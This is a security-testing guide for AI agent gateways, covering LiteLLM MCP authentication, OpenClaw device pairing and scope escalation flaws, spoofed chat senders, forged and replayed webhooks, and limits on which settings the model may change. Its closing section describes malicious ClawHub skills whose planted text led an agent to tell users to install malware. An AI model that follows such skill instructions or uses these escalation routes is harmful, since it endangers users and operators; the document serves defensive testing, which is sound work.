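LiteLLM has since begun requiring operators to declare their login method. *July stability update* (Jaffer, Lo and colleagues, July 2026) explains that LiteLLM used to infer the method from whichever credentials the operator had filled in. Two parts of the code could read the same settings differently, and some MCP requests skipped the normal checks. LiteLLM now also raises an error in any case that the code does not handle. Of the 134 bugs that the team fixed in two weeks, 50 were in the MCP part of LiteLLM, and most of the 134 were found only in staging or through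 users' reports.

LiteLLM's *MCP OAuth Passthrough* describes two of the methods. With `true_passthrough`, LiteLLM checks nothing, and only the outside service can block a request. With `oauth_delegate`, callers log in to LiteLLM with one credential and send a second one for the outside service.

To test either, the tester needs a stand-in for the outside service. The stand-in must reject bad tokens and record every request. Under `oauth_delegate`, LiteLLM must refuse a bad LiteLLM credential and send nothing to the stand-in. Under `true_passthrough`, LiteLLM should forward the bad token to the stand-in and return the stand-in's refusal to the caller, and no tool should run.

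The test also has to make a tool call, because a successful connection is little evidence that the token works. LiteLLM does not detect when an outside token has been revoked or was issued for a different service. It forwards the token, and the service rejects it on the request that uses it. If a request covers several servers, LiteLLM returns an empty tool list for any server where login fails. The test should check for the tool names, because it may not receive an error code.

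### Browsers, local connections and proxy headers

Browsers add an Origin header to WebSocket requests to identify the site the page came from, and the page cannot change it. A test of the gateway's check on this header connects with the correct password and a foreign origin, and passes if the gateway refuses. The password must be correct because the gateway would refuse a wrong one whatever the origin. A control connection uses the same password with the origin of the platform's own web interface, and the gateway should accept it. The test should also try an origin that merely begins with the permitted address, and the value "null", which browsers send for some isolated pages. Programs other than browsers can put anything in this header, so the check cannot replace a login.

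To test the rate limit, the tester connects from the same machine, logs in once with the right password as the control, and then sends wrong passwords until the limit should apply. The right password must then fail too, until the lock-out ends. A single counter for all local programs would let a malicious web page lock out the operator's own app, so the test should also confirm that an app the operator has already approved can still connect.

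Many servers sit behind a reverse proxy, which receives requests from the internet and forwards them with headers that give the caller's real address. A caller who reaches the server directly can forge these headers. One test connects from another machine with a header that gives a false local address, and checks that the server still treats the caller as remote. Another runs the proxy on the same machine as the server, so that every request arrives over a local connection, and checks that no request gets local privileges just because the connection is local. The control checks that the server recognises the caller's true address when the approved proxy supplies it.

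The Host header, which names the server the caller wants, needs the same treatment. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-49468*, a forged Host header could make LiteLLM's login check misidentify the requested address, which under certain conditions let callers use management functions without logging in. Version 1.84.0 fixed this too.

Default settings need their own test, run on an installation that follows the quickstart guide exactly. From another machine, the tester tries the management functions with no credential, then with every key or password in the documentation. Every attempt must fail. A server that refuses to start until the operator sets a key also passes, provided that it starts and accepts a login once the key is set.

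### Generating the endpoint list from the running server

All these tests depend on knowing every endpoint. Vulners' *CVE-2026-2652* describes how MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning models, required a login on some endpoints but left others open even when the operator had turned authentication on. LiteLLM's structure makes the same mistake easy. According to LiteLLM's *Gateway Auth Reference*, its streaming MCP endpoints bypass the login step that the web framework, FastAPI, applies elsewhere, so testing an ordinary endpoint doesn't show whether the streaming ones are protected.

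FastAPI keeps a table of the routes it serves, and a test can read that table from the running server. The published API description is a less reliable source because developers can hide routes from it. LiteLLM's developers seem to have run into this problem, since the change list for *pypi litellm 1.93.0* includes a test of the spending-data routes that covers the hidden ones.

The test compares the table with a file where developers state who may call each address: anyone, any logged-in user, an administrator, or a caller that an outside service checks. If an address, method or transport has no entry in the file, the build fails. Whoever adds a route therefore has to decide how to protect it before merging, and the credential tests pick it up from the file. Entries for public addresses should match the exact path, because a loose text match contributed to the authentication failure in LiteLLM.

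The table does not list every route. Some routes appear only when the operator turns on a feature or adds a tool server, so the test installation needs those features and servers in place. A component that does its own routing may appear as a single entry, and developers then have to list its addresses separately. LiteLLM's streaming MCP endpoint has four forms of address, including one for each tool server and one for each named set of tools.

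Each entry also needs a sample request that works with a valid login, because the server may reject an incomplete request before it checks the credential. For an address that deletes something, the sample request should target a throwaway object.

The list deserves a positive control as well. Add an unprotected dummy route to a test build and check that the build fails.

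## OpenClaw's device pairing and permission scopes

Once a caller has logged in to OpenClaw's gateway, the connection's role and scopes determine what the caller may do. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* describes two roles. The node role lets the agent run commands on another machine, such as a phone or laptop. The operator role is for controlling the gateway, and its permissions are divided into six scopes.

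| Scope | What it permits |
| --- | --- |
| `operator.read` | Reading status, logs and sessions |
| `operator.write` | Sending messages and calling tools, plus everything in `operator.read` |
| `operator.pairing` | Listing, approving and removing devices |
| `operator.approvals` | Deciding on requests to run commands or plug-in actions |
| `operator.talk.secrets` | Reading the voice settings with their secrets |
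| `operator.admin` | Everything above, plus changing the configuration |

Scopes can limit the damage if someone steals a phone that has only read access, as long as the thief can't use the phone to gain more access. People who distrust each other still need separate gateways.

### From request to revocation

Pairing takes a device through a series of states: requested, pending, approved, and perhaps later re-paired or revoked. OpenClaw had vulnerabilities at every stage in 2026. (It numbers its versions by date, so 2026.2.25 comes from late February.)

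A device first connects with its own identity and requests a role and scopes, which it should not receive until somebody approves the request. According to OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* (2026), versions 2026.2.22 to 2026.2.24 let a client that knew the gateway's shared password present an unapproved device identity and give itself `operator.admin`. Version 2026.2.25 closed that route, but some clients could still claim scopes by presenting no device identity, a flaw that Mondoo's *GHSA-rqpp-rjj8-7wv8* describes for back-end programs. Version 2026.3.12 fixed it and added regression tests for that route. Web sessions behind a trusted proxy had a similar flaw until version 2026.3.22, according to OSV's *GHSA-48vw-m3qc-wr99* (2026). Like PraisonAI's loaders, these are sibling paths, and testing one did not prevent a similar flaw in the next.

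Some devices start from a setup code, which may be a QR code scanned with a phone. According to OpenClaw's *Node pairing*, the code contains a single-use token that expires after ten minutes. Some codes also contained long-lived credentials, which is a separate flaw. Before version 2026.5.4, people allowed to send the agent commands over Telegram, Discord or Slack could issue these codes without the pairing scope. Corgea's *OpenClaw* explains that they could then enrol a device, which kept its access until somebody removed it. GitLab's *GHSA-xr4f-mjxj-w6w5* (2026) dates the advisory to 2 July, about two months after the fix, and rates the flaw's severity at 8.3 out of 10.

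A pairing request stays pending for up to five minutes. OpenClaw's *Devices* describes how the operator reviews the requested access and approves the request by its exact ID. Two flaws allowed interference with pending requests. Corgea's *OpenClaw* describes the first, CVE-2026-53862, which let someone with a setup token reuse it before approval to request broader scopes. Version 2026.5.12 fixed this. Version 2026.3.22 had already fixed a related problem on first use, in which setup codes were not tied to the role and scopes their issuer intended, according to Mondoo's *GHSA-gg9v-mgcp-v6m7*. The second flaw let a paired device with limited pairing rights see other devices' requests and act on them. GitLab's *GHSA-xrq9-jm7v-g9h7* (2026) lists 2026.4.20 as the fixed version.

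When an approved device reconnects to ask for more access or to repair a faulty record, OpenClaw should keep the old approval and create a new pending request. In versions up to 2026.3.24, however, a local reconnection with the shared password could raise a device from read to admin access without approval, according to GitLab's *GHSA-fqw4-mph7-2vr8* (2026).

CVE-2026-53852 also concerns re-pairing. If a repair request lists no scopes, OpenClaw can give the device the scopes of its old token. A check that covers only the requested scopes can't prevent this, because an empty request has no scopes to reject. OSV's *CVE-2026-53852* (2026) reports that before version 2026.4.25, these empty requests skipped the check and could restore broader scopes than intended.

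Finally, revoking access must also apply to connections that are already open. Before version 2026.3.31, replacing a device's token left its existing WebSocket connections working, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41356* (2026). Someone who had already connected with a stolen token could stay connected after it was replaced.

These flaws lead to the following tests.

| State | Attacker's input | Forbidden effect | Positive control |
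| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the request | A chat sender who may use commands but is not the owner asks for a setup code | The gateway creates a code | The owner asks in the same chat |
| Requested | An unapproved device connects with the correct shared password and claims admin | The device changes a harmless admin-only setting | The same device changes it after an administrator approves the request |
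| Pending | A device reuses a setup code to ask for broader scopes | The pending request becomes broader | The first use creates a request with the original scopes |
| Pending | A device tries to list and approve the request of another device with the same scopes | It sees or changes that request | It sees its own request |
| Re-paired | A device with read access reconnects and asks for admin | It gets admin before anyone approves | It gets admin after an administrator approves |
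| Re-paired | A device that had admin sends an empty repair request, and someone without admin approves it | The device gets admin back | An administrator approves the same request |
| Revoked | A device makes a call over a connection that it opened before the operator replaced its token | The call succeeds | The same call succeeds before the replacement |

Several settings can spoil these tests. The first row needs the bundled pairing plug-in, which provides the chat command. More importantly, according to its November 2026 documentation, OpenClaw automatically approves new devices and scope upgrades from the same machine by default. A test that runs on one machine may therefore never produce a pending request unless it sets `autoApproveLocal` to false. The default looks close to the behaviour that GitLab's March advisory rated critical. OpenClaw justifies it on the grounds that anyone with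 ordinary access to the machine can already read the shared gateway token. That is less convincing on a computer with several users, which is one of the cases for which OpenClaw offers `autoApproveLocal`.

Some web endpoints give anyone with the shared password the full default set of operator scopes, even if the caller asks for fewer. OpenClaw documents this as intended, so a test that expects narrower access there would report a false violation. OpenClaw also documents that jobs a device has scheduled keep running after the operator revokes its token. An operator who revokes a stolen device's access should therefore also check for jobs it scheduled.

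### Who may grant which scopes

The main invariant is that a device receives a scope only if the device requested it, the approver holds it, and it is on record as approved for that device. At the first approval there is no record yet, so only the first two conditions apply.

For example, `operator.read`, `operator.approvals` and `operator.talk.secrets` don't include one another, so an approver who holds only the first two may grant a request for `operator.read` but not a request for both `operator.read` and `operator.talk.secrets`.

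Each scope can be in neither set, only in the approver's set, in both sets, or only in the request. With three scopes, that makes 4³ = 64 combinations. The approver may grant the whole request if no scope is only in the request, which is true of 3³ = 27 combinations. In the other 37, the gateway must either refuse the request or grant only the requested scopes that the approver holds.

| Number of scopes requested | Combinations | Approver may grant all | Approver may not grant all |
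| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| One | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Two | 24 | 6 | 18 |
| Three | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 64 | 27 | 37 |

An empty request must grant no scopes, regardless of which scopes the approver holds. That leaves 19 combinations as positive controls, in which the device must receive the scopes it requested.

If the platform treats a repair request that lists no scopes as a request for the device's old scopes, it has to fill those scopes in before it checks the approver, and the test should do the same. For a device that used to have all three scopes, such a request then belongs in the row for three, and only an approver who holds all three may grant it. OpenClaw's command for replacing a token avoids the ambiguity because leaving out the scopes keeps the current ones, while a separate option, `--no-scopes`, requests none.

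The approver in these tests also needs `operator.pairing` in all 64 combinations, or the gateway refuses before it compares the sets. A paired device without admin can approve only its own requests, so the approver should connect another way, such as through a trusted proxy that declares its scopes.

The number of permitted combinations changes if some scopes include others. With `operator.read`, `operator.write` and `operator.admin`, it rises from 27 to 43 if an approver who holds admin may grant anything and one who holds write may also grant read. If write does not let an approver grant read, the number is 41. OpenClaw's stated rules allow either interpretation, because write satisfies read, but an approver must hold the requested scope itself or admin. Whoever writes the test has to find out which interpretation is intended, or two of the 64 expected results may be wrong.

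The third set matters when someone replaces a device's token. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes a critical flaw in this operation. The gateway compared the requested scopes with those approved for the device, but not with the caller's own. A caller with only `operator.pairing` could therefore create an admin token for any device that already had admin approval. If the gateway controlled other machines, the caller could then run commands on them. Version 2026.3.11 added the missing comparison.

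Three scopes and three sets give 512 combinations, of which 125 satisfy the invariant. The faulty check would have accepted 216, including 91 that it should have refused. The faulty and correct checks always agree when the caller and the device have the same scopes, so a quick test that uses one device for both would have missed the flaw. The suite needs one case with a weak caller and a strong device, and another with the reverse.

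Roles need the same tests as scopes. Before version 2026.4.8, replacing a token could also give a device a role that nobody had approved, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-42422* (2026).

The subset rule does not catch every flaw. In GHSA-xrq9, one device could act on another device's request while staying within its own allowed scopes, so all 64 combinations could pass on the vulnerable version. Detecting this flaw requires a test with two devices that checks which device the request belongs to.

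### The same approval through a chat command

Other operations besides token replacement also failed to check the approver's scopes. The main approval method had this fault until version 2026.3.22, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-35639* (2026). OSV's *CVE-2026-33577* (2026) describes the same fault in node approval, where it was fixed in version 2026.3.28. The fault also appeared in the chat command `/pair approve`, which "reopened" the escalation, according to the title of GitLab's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026).

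Wu Long's *When /pair approve Bypasses the Scope Guard* traces the chat command's flaw to an optional parameter. The core approval function compared the request with the approver's scopes only if the calling code passed those scopes. The chat command checked that the user had some right to manage pairing, then called the function without passing the user's scopes. A user with only `operator.pairing` could therefore approve a request for admin. The core function already had tests, but they could not show whether the chat command called the function correctly.

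The fix took eight lines, but Wu Long also argues for making the parameter mandatory. OpenClaw is written in TypeScript, so the compiler could then reject any call that leaves it out. The function should also reject calls with missing scopes at run time, since plug-in developers may compile their code separately. The simplest regression test runs the same 64 combinations through every route that can approve a device.

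Nodes need further test cases because the scopes their approver needs depend on the commands the node offers. An older version of OpenClaw's documentation lists three commands that require an approver with the admin scope, all related to running programs on the node. By November 2026, OpenClaw had added others, including browser control, listing folders, and changing the node's own rules for approving commands. Someone has to decide who may approve each new command, which is easy to forget.

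### Settings that nobody had classified

OpenClaw's guard on configuration changes failed for exactly this reason, when its hand-kept denylist fell behind the schema.

OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* reports that version 2026.4.20 extended the denylist to settings it had missed, including the sandbox policy, gateway authentication, plug-ins and MCP servers. But other settings were still open. According to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), version 2026.4.23, released three days later judging by the version numbers, replaced the denylist with an allowlist that let the model change only a few settings for prompts, models, and when the agent responds to mentions. The guard refused changes to all other settings, so new ones were protected by default.

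An allowlist still needs tests, because a developer may add a sensitive setting inside a group that the list already allows. The tests can come from the schema itself:

1. Read every setting from the schema of the build under test.
2. Look up each one in a file where developers mark it as open to the model or reserved for the operator. If a setting has no entry, fail the build.
3. For each reserved setting, have the mock model try to change it to a different valid value. Use every action that can write the configuration, and compare the stored configuration before and after.
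4. As the positive control, have an administrator make the same change. If that fails too, the value was probably invalid, and the model's failure says nothing about the guard.
5. Where the schema accepts arbitrary names, as it might for plug-in settings, try a made-up one. The guard should refuse it.

The second step only shows that somebody made a decision about each setting. A developer in a hurry may mark a dangerous setting as open to the model to make the build pass, so changes to the file deserve a security review.

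OpenClaw had already used this technique elsewhere, two months before it replaced the configuration denylist. OSV's *GHSA-2hm8-rqrm-xfjq* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in which some calls to the gateway used broad default scopes instead of the narrowest scope for each method. In version 2026.2.19, the developers put the scopes for all core methods into a single table and added tests that fail if a core method is missing from the table. These tests would not have caught the flaw in `/pair approve`, because that command belongs to a plug-in and the tests covered only core methods.

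By September 2026, the agent's configuration tool had changed again and could read the configuration but no longer write it, according to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*. A test whose positive control changes a harmless setting through this tool would now be inconclusive on every run. The suite should check that the tool still has no write action, and test the other ways to change settings. One is the chat command `/config set`, which needs admin even though sending an ordinary message needs only `operator.write`. The test should send this command as a caller with only write access and check that the setting stays the same, then send it as an administrator and check that the setting changes.

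### Checking pairing with TLA+

Some pairing flaws depend on the order in which two requests arrive, and an ordinary test may never produce the order that triggers the flaw. OpenClaw has models for such cases in TLA+, a language for describing a system as states and the steps between them. A program called TLC checks every state a model can reach within set limits. If a state breaks a stated rule, TLC prints the steps that led to it.

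OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)* calls the models a "security regression suite". They cover the gateway's network exposure, commands on nodes, pairing for chat senders, commands in group chats, and the routing of private messages into separate sessions. vignesh07's *clawdbot-formal-models* describes green models, which represent the intended behaviour and must pass, and red models, which contain a deliberate bug and must fail. When a red model fails, TLC prints the steps that expose the bug.

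One pair of models concerns the cap on pending requests, which limits how many chat senders can wait for approval on each channel. Suppose the cap is three and two requests are already pending. When a third request arrives, the gateway counts two pending requests and accepts it. A fourth arrives before the third is saved, so the gateway again counts two and accepts that one as well. It then saves both, leaving four requests pending.

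In the red model, counting and saving are separate steps, so TLC must find this sequence. In the green model, they are a single step that no other request can interrupt, and TLC must find no sequence that exceeds the cap. If the red model passed, the rule or the model would be wrong, and a pass on the green model would not be evidence that the cap holds. Running a regression test against the vulnerable version of a program likewise checks that the test can detect the bug.

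The red model's failure also suggests a repeatable test of the real code. The test pauses the third request just after the gateway counts the pending ones, sends the fourth, and then lets the third continue. There must never be more than three pending requests. If the code uses a lock, the fourth request will wait for the third, so the test must release the third without waiting for the fourth to finish. As a positive control, the same two requests must both succeed when there is room for both.

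OpenClaw acknowledges two main limits of the models. TLC explores only a bounded number of states, so it can miss a flaw that needs, say, more simultaneous requests than the model allows. The models are also separate from the TypeScript code, so developers can change one without the other. To detect some of this drift, vignesh07 wrote a script that extracts the names and groups of tools from OpenClaw's source. The script would reveal a change to the names or groups, but not to the logic of the pairing code.

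The models' documented claims about pairing cover only expiry, the cap and duplicate requests. None rules out an approver granting scopes they do not hold, so the models would not have caught the scope flaws described above even if they had run on every change.

The models do not run on every change. In January 2026 they ran automatically in their own repository, and vignesh07 planned to add a job to compare them with OpenClaw's code. By July, OpenClaw was reporting that GitHub could not find the repository. In late October the repository was still not publicly reachable, the documentation no longer gave instructions for running the models, and OpenClaw's automated checks did not include them. A developer can therefore break a property the models describe without any model failing.

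## Messaging channels: senders who could pass as someone else

Someone who messages an OpenClaw agent through Telegram or Slack has no paired device and no scopes. Their access depends on `allowFrom`, the operator's list of permitted senders. In early 2026, many of OpenClaw's adapters could match the wrong person to an entry on that list.

### Names that other people can take

Nextcloud Talk is the chat service of Nextcloud, a file-sharing suite. Each message it delivers carries a fixed account ID and a display name, which users can change. OpenClaw's adapter for Nextcloud Talk, an optional plug-in, accepted a sender if either one matched an account the operator had permitted. If the operator had permitted the account `alice`, any other user could change their display name to "alice" and give the agent orders. OSV's *GHSA-r5h9-vjqc-hq3r* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and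 lists 2026.2.6 as the adapter's first fixed version.

Telegram gives every account a permanent number. Users can also register a username, which somebody else can claim if they give it up. The Telegram adapter accepted both. An attacker had to wait for a listed username to become free, which probably explains the lower score of 6.9 in OSV's *GHSA-mj5r-hh7j-4gxf* (2026). Since version 2026.2.14, the adapter has accepted only the number.

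Developers fixed both flaws mainly by deleting code. In the Nextcloud adapter, they also removed "name" from the match types that the checking function can return, so the TypeScript compiler now rejects any code that still uses it.

These are two of the 13 advisories in the February snapshot that Suwansathit and colleagues attribute to editable names. Some of the others involve different unreliable ways of matching senders. Matrix accounts belong to a particular server, but OSV's *GHSA-rmxw-jxxx-4cpc* records that the adapter could ignore the server, so an `alice` on any server could pass as the permitted one. The Discord adapter simplified names before comparing them, and according to GitLab's *GHSA-4cqv-h74h-93j4* (2026), two different names could become identical.

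### A passing test for the wrong behaviour

The Telegram adapter had passing tests for its sender list. One of them checked that a group message got through when the list contained the sender's username. Suwansathit and colleagues found that developers reversed this test as part of the fix, renaming it to say that the adapter blocks such messages and changing the expected number of calls from one to zero.

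The original test checked that operators could list approved senders by username, and testing this requires only one sender. But when the same person holds the username and the account behind it, matching on the username gives the same result as matching on the account, so the test could not tell the unsafe check from the safe one. The invariant is that only accounts the operator has approved can reach the agent. Testing it requires a second account that has acquired the first one's username, and the test's author has to decide what should happen to the second account's message.

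The old test also made the flaw harder to fix, because a developer who removed username matching would have seen the test fail and might well have put the matching back. Teams can find similar cases in their own suites by listing the access tests in which a message should get through and checking which fields in each message an outsider could control.

The reversed test also needs a positive control, in which the same sender gets through once the list contains their account number.

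### Moving old configurations to account numbers

The fix disabled every username already on operators' lists. Without further changes, legitimate users would have lost access for no visible reason, and an operator in a hurry might have opened the bot to everyone. OpenClaw therefore added a warning to its security audit and extended its repair command, `openclaw doctor --fix`, to look up the Telegram account that holds each listed username and replace the name with the account's number. The command needs the bot's token, and OSV describes it as best-effort.

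Telegram can only report who holds the username now. If the username has already passed to someone else, the repair puts a stranger's number on the list, where it looks like a verified entry. Operators should check the numbers against people they know before relying on them.

Up to version 2026.3.28, another Telegram migration mistakenly copied the senders permitted on the default Telegram account to all the operator's other Telegram accounts, according to OSV's *GHSA-f693-58pc-2gfr* (2026). A migration test should start from an old configuration with two bot accounts, each with its own permitted sender, and compare who can reach each bot before and after the migration. The migration must not give anyone new access or remove a permitted sender's access. A username that Telegram cannot resolve must stay blocked.

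### The same mistake at start-up

On 24 February 2026, *fix(security): make allowFrom id-only by default with dangerous name opt-in (#24907)*, a change to OpenClaw, turned off name matching by default across OpenClaw's channels. Operators who want name matching must set `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching`.

VPN Central's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* describes adapters for Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams that checked incoming messages against fixed IDs, but converted any names on the allowlist to IDs at startup. An attacker who took a listed name before a restart could get their own ID onto the list. The migration tool poses the same risk once, but these adapters posed it at every restart. The Slack fix came in version 2026.5.3, according to OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026), and the Discord fix in 2026.5.7, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-53849*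 (2026).

A test that only sends messages to a running adapter cannot find this flaw. The researchers found it with agentgg, a tool that turns past advisories into rules for searching source code. One of these rules flagged all five adapters.

### Forged webhooks

Checking a fixed ID helps only if the message came from the messaging service. Many services deliver messages by webhook, which is an HTTP request to an address on the operator's server. Anyone who can reach that address can send a request naming any sender, so the adapter has to verify where each request came from. Suwansathit and colleagues count ten advisories in the February snapshot in which this check failed.

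Some adapters skipped the check when the operator had not configured it. Telegram can include a shared secret with each request, but if the operator had not set one, OpenClaw accepted messages forged in any sender's name. Averlon's *GHSA-fhvm-j76f-qmjv* gives 2026.2.1 as the fixed version. The advisory's title is about a failed channel lookup, so anyone choosing advisories by title would miss it. According to GitLab, the adapter for Telnyx, a telephone service, likewise accepted unsigned events if the operator had not supplied Telnyx's public key.

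Other adapters made exceptions for certain traffic. The adapter for Twilio, another telephone service, had a compatibility option for the free version of ngrok, a tunnelling service, and the option let unsigned requests through. The adapter for BlueBubbles, which relays iMessages, trusted any request from the same machine, including internet traffic that a reverse proxy on that machine had forwarded.

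Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared test suite for webhooks would have exposed the Telegram, Telnyx and Twilio flaws before release. The suite would have exposed the Twilio flaw only with the ngrok option turned on. OpenClaw had documented that option as "less secure", and tests of the default settings would have missed the flaw. The suite should run once for each documented option that affects verification.

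They also recommend checking every webhook with HMAC-SHA256, a method of signing a message with a shared secret. But an adapter has to use whatever method the service uses. Telnyx signs each message with a private key, while Telegram sends the same secret every time. A test that alters a message in transit therefore works for Telnyx but not for Telegram, whose secret doesn't depend on the message.

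### Replayed webhooks

An attacker who captures a genuine request can send it again, and its signature will still be valid. To stop this, the adapter needs a record of the requests it has already handled. OpenClaw's adapters got this wrong in several ways:

- **Nextcloud Talk** kept no lasting record, so a copy could work after a restart. Version 2026.2.25 added one, according to OSV's *GHSA-r9q5-c7qc-p26w* (2026).
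- **Twilio** requests were identified by a header that the signature did not cover. GitLab's *GHSA-gcj7-r3hg-m7w6* (2026) explains that changing this header made a copy look new.
- **Plivo**, a third telephone service, signs the web address. The signature check put the address's parameters in a standard order first, but the replay check did not, so a copy with reordered parameters passed both, as OSV's *CVE-2026-41395* (2026) records.
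- **Telnyx** signatures can be written in two text encodings. The replay check treated them as two different requests, according to GitLab's *GHSA-m958-864j-xq5w* (2026).

In the last three cases, an exact copy might have failed, so a test that sent only exact copies could have passed. The test should also send copies with as much changed as possible without invalidating the signature. It should count how many times the agent runs and ignore the response code, since an adapter may reasonably acknowledge a duplicate and then discard it.

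Replay checks can also block legitimate events. Corgea lists a flaw in which the Zalo adapter's record of past events could suppress events meant for a different webhook target.

### A contract test for every adapter

A contract test can run all these cases against every adapter. Each adapter supplies one function that builds a message in its service's format and another that signs it. The suite delivers the message the way the service would, either to the webhook address or through a stand-in server that the adapter fetches it from. The suite also puts a mock model behind the gateway and counts the messages that reach it.

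In the table, the operator has permitted account A by its fixed ID but has not permitted account B. The list of permitted accounts also contains a leftover entry for A's old username. The faulty Telegram code compared usernames with the entries on this list, so a list of only fixed IDs would have hidden the flaw.

| Case | Must not reach the model | Must reach the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same name, different account | A message from B, using A's name and then A's ID as its display name | A message from A under the same name |
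| Renamed account | A message from B, after B takes A's old display name and the adapter restarts | A message from A under its new name |
| Reassigned username | A message from B, after B claims the username that A gave up | A message from A without a username |
| Missing sender | A message with no sender field, and one with an empty field | The same message with A's ID |
| Bad or absent signature | A's message with no signature, and with a wrong one | The same message with the right signature |
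| Replay | A second copy of A's message, sent at once and again after a restart | A new message from A with the same text |
| Group or direct message | A group message from A, whom the operator approved only for direct messages | A direct message from A |

The signature test should send the copy with the invalid signature before the genuine one. An adapter that records a message before verifying it would then discard the genuine copy as a duplicate, which would let an attacker block real messages.

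If an adapter has a `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching` option, the suite can include another control that repeats the reassigned username case with the option on. B's message should now be accepted. If it isn't, the forged message never matched the leftover entry, and the earlier refusal is inconclusive.

The missing sender case comes from OpenClaw's voice-call plug-in, which accepted callers with no number and compared only the ends of phone numbers, according to the security company AISLE. Every number ends with the empty string, so comparing endings can let an anonymous caller through. It can also admit a longer number that ends with a permitted one, so adapters for telephone services should refuse those numbers too. Before OpenClaw version 2026.3.8, an empty list of group senders could admit everyone in a permitted Microsoft Teams channel, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-34506*.

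The last row is based on two different mistakes. GitLab reports that the iMessage adapter let people into groups because the operator had approved them for direct messages. OSV's *GHSA-2ch6-x3g4-7759* (2026) describes the other mistake, in which OpenClaw's list of people who may issue commands also accepted the ID of a conversation, which everyone in a group shares. The developers fixed the second mistake and added two tests, one for the refusal and one showing that direct messages still worked. According to OpenClaw's *access control*, pairing permits only direct messages, but the first sender approved on a fresh installation can also become the command owner, so the test should appoint a different owner before it approves A.

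The suite should repeat the sender-identity tests for each kind of event that an adapter handles. GitLab's *GHSA-w5ww-7chg-mxcq* (2026) describes Telegram button presses that were not checked against the list of permitted command senders, although typed commands had their own check. The suite should also test whether an unapproved sender can cause effects other than sending a message to the model. GitLab's *GHSA-h656-5vcf-cm23* (2026) describes a Telegram adapter that downloaded a stranger's attachments and saved them to disk before it checked the sender. Sender checks do not protect against hostile text in a message from a permitted sender.

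OpenClaw already runs contract tests against every channel plug-in. Its documentation lists nine for channels, most of which cover matters such as setup, message format and threading. The tests for inbound messages and group policy are the closest to the cases above, but none is listed specifically for sender identity, webhook signatures or replays. Individual adapters may test these themselves, but when the Telegram adapter's developers did so, they wrote a test that passed only if the flaw was present.

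According to the same documentation, OpenClaw's default unit test run, `pnpm test`, skips the contract tests. The project's automated checks run them, and developers can run the channel tests with `pnpm test:contracts:channels`. The page also lists a group called `core-contracts` in the default run, so developers should check the output to see which tests ran. The sender cases need no live model or real chat account, so it would make sense to include them in the default run. A developer whose change to an adapter breaks sender matching would then see the failure before sharing the code.

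## A malicious skill on ClawHub: testing untrusted plug-ins

Sender checks limit who may give an agent orders, but an operator can still let in a stranger's instructions by installing a skill. Around the end of January 2026, OpenClaw's public registry, ClawHub, offered a skill named yahoofinance. According to its instructions, stock data would not load until the user installed a helper program. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the skill had no financial functions and that the helper program was malware.

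The agent passed the request on to the user, who ran the program outside the platform. OpenClaw's command policy covers only commands that the agent runs, so OpenClaw never checked the program. Every test of the command policy could have passed on the same machine. A virus scan of the skill could easily have missed the malware too, because the skill contained only text that pointed to downloads elsewhere.

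Reading the text worked better. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) lists 386 malicious skills, including 16 from yahoofinance's publisher. OpenSourceMalware's researchers found their first within minutes, and many of the skills had the malicious instructions in the opening paragraph. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which used a fake prerequisite, as yahoofinance did. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found the same trick in 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and attributes the lack of variety to a few large campaigns.

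### Whether an installed plug-in deserves trust

According to OpenClaw's *Security Policy*, installing or enabling a plug-in gives it the same trust as local code. The maintainers close reports that show only a malicious plug-in reading files or running commands after a trusted operator installed it. A report has to show that the plug-in crossed a boundary, for example by loading without authentication or bypassing an allowlist. GitLab's *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (2026) lists an advisory that exists only to clarify this point.

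A skill, by contrast, is text and can act only through the model or the user. The same policy treats the model as untrusted, so if a skill leads the model to call a forbidden command, the command policy should still block the call.

The objection to trusting plug-ins and skills in this way is that users can't judge what they install. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, call the difference between what users approve and what a skill does the "consent gap". In the demonstration they use as an example, a GIF-making skill silently downloaded and ran ransomware. Other users' opinions are little help. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, examined 65,175 ClawHub listings in June and found that 78% had neither a star nor a comment. Of the skills they could read, 85% contained signs of privileged actions, such as running shell commands.

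Reading a skill carefully before installing it may not protect users if the skill changes later. Unit 42, the security research team at Palo Alto Networks, found a financial advice skill that fetched its recommendations from the publisher's server on every use. Unit 42 points out that the publisher could therefore change them after installation.

Suppose a test finds that an enabled plug-in can read a private key. This is normal under OpenClaw's policy, which fits how the code works. Plug-ins run inside the gateway's process, so a test that required confinement would fail on every build until OpenClaw redesigned the plug-in system. Others would call the result a failure because the operator could not have known the risk, which is also a fair point. A team can run the same test under either view, as long as it writes down beforehand which result its own policy expects.

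### What a scanner's error rates mean at the gate

If users can't judge a skill, a registry could scan it and block it if the scanner flags it. Liu and colleagues built a scanner, SkillScan, that searches for known patterns and then uses a language model to assess the candidates. They ran it on 31,132 skills from two other marketplaces and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them.

About half of the skills flagged as vulnerable (12.8% of the total) had only minor problems, such as dependencies without a fixed version. Another 5.2% of the total had patterns that suggest malice. A manual review of the 87 riskiest skills found clear signs of malicious intent in only 23.

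To measure SkillScan's accuracy, two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand and judged 63 of them vulnerable. SkillScan flagged 60 skills, including 52 of those 63. Its precision, the share of flagged skills that were vulnerable, was 52/60, or 86.7%. Its recall, the share of vulnerable skills that it flagged, was 52/63, or 82.5%. The other 8 flagged skills were among the 137 judged not vulnerable, a false alarm rate of 5.8%.

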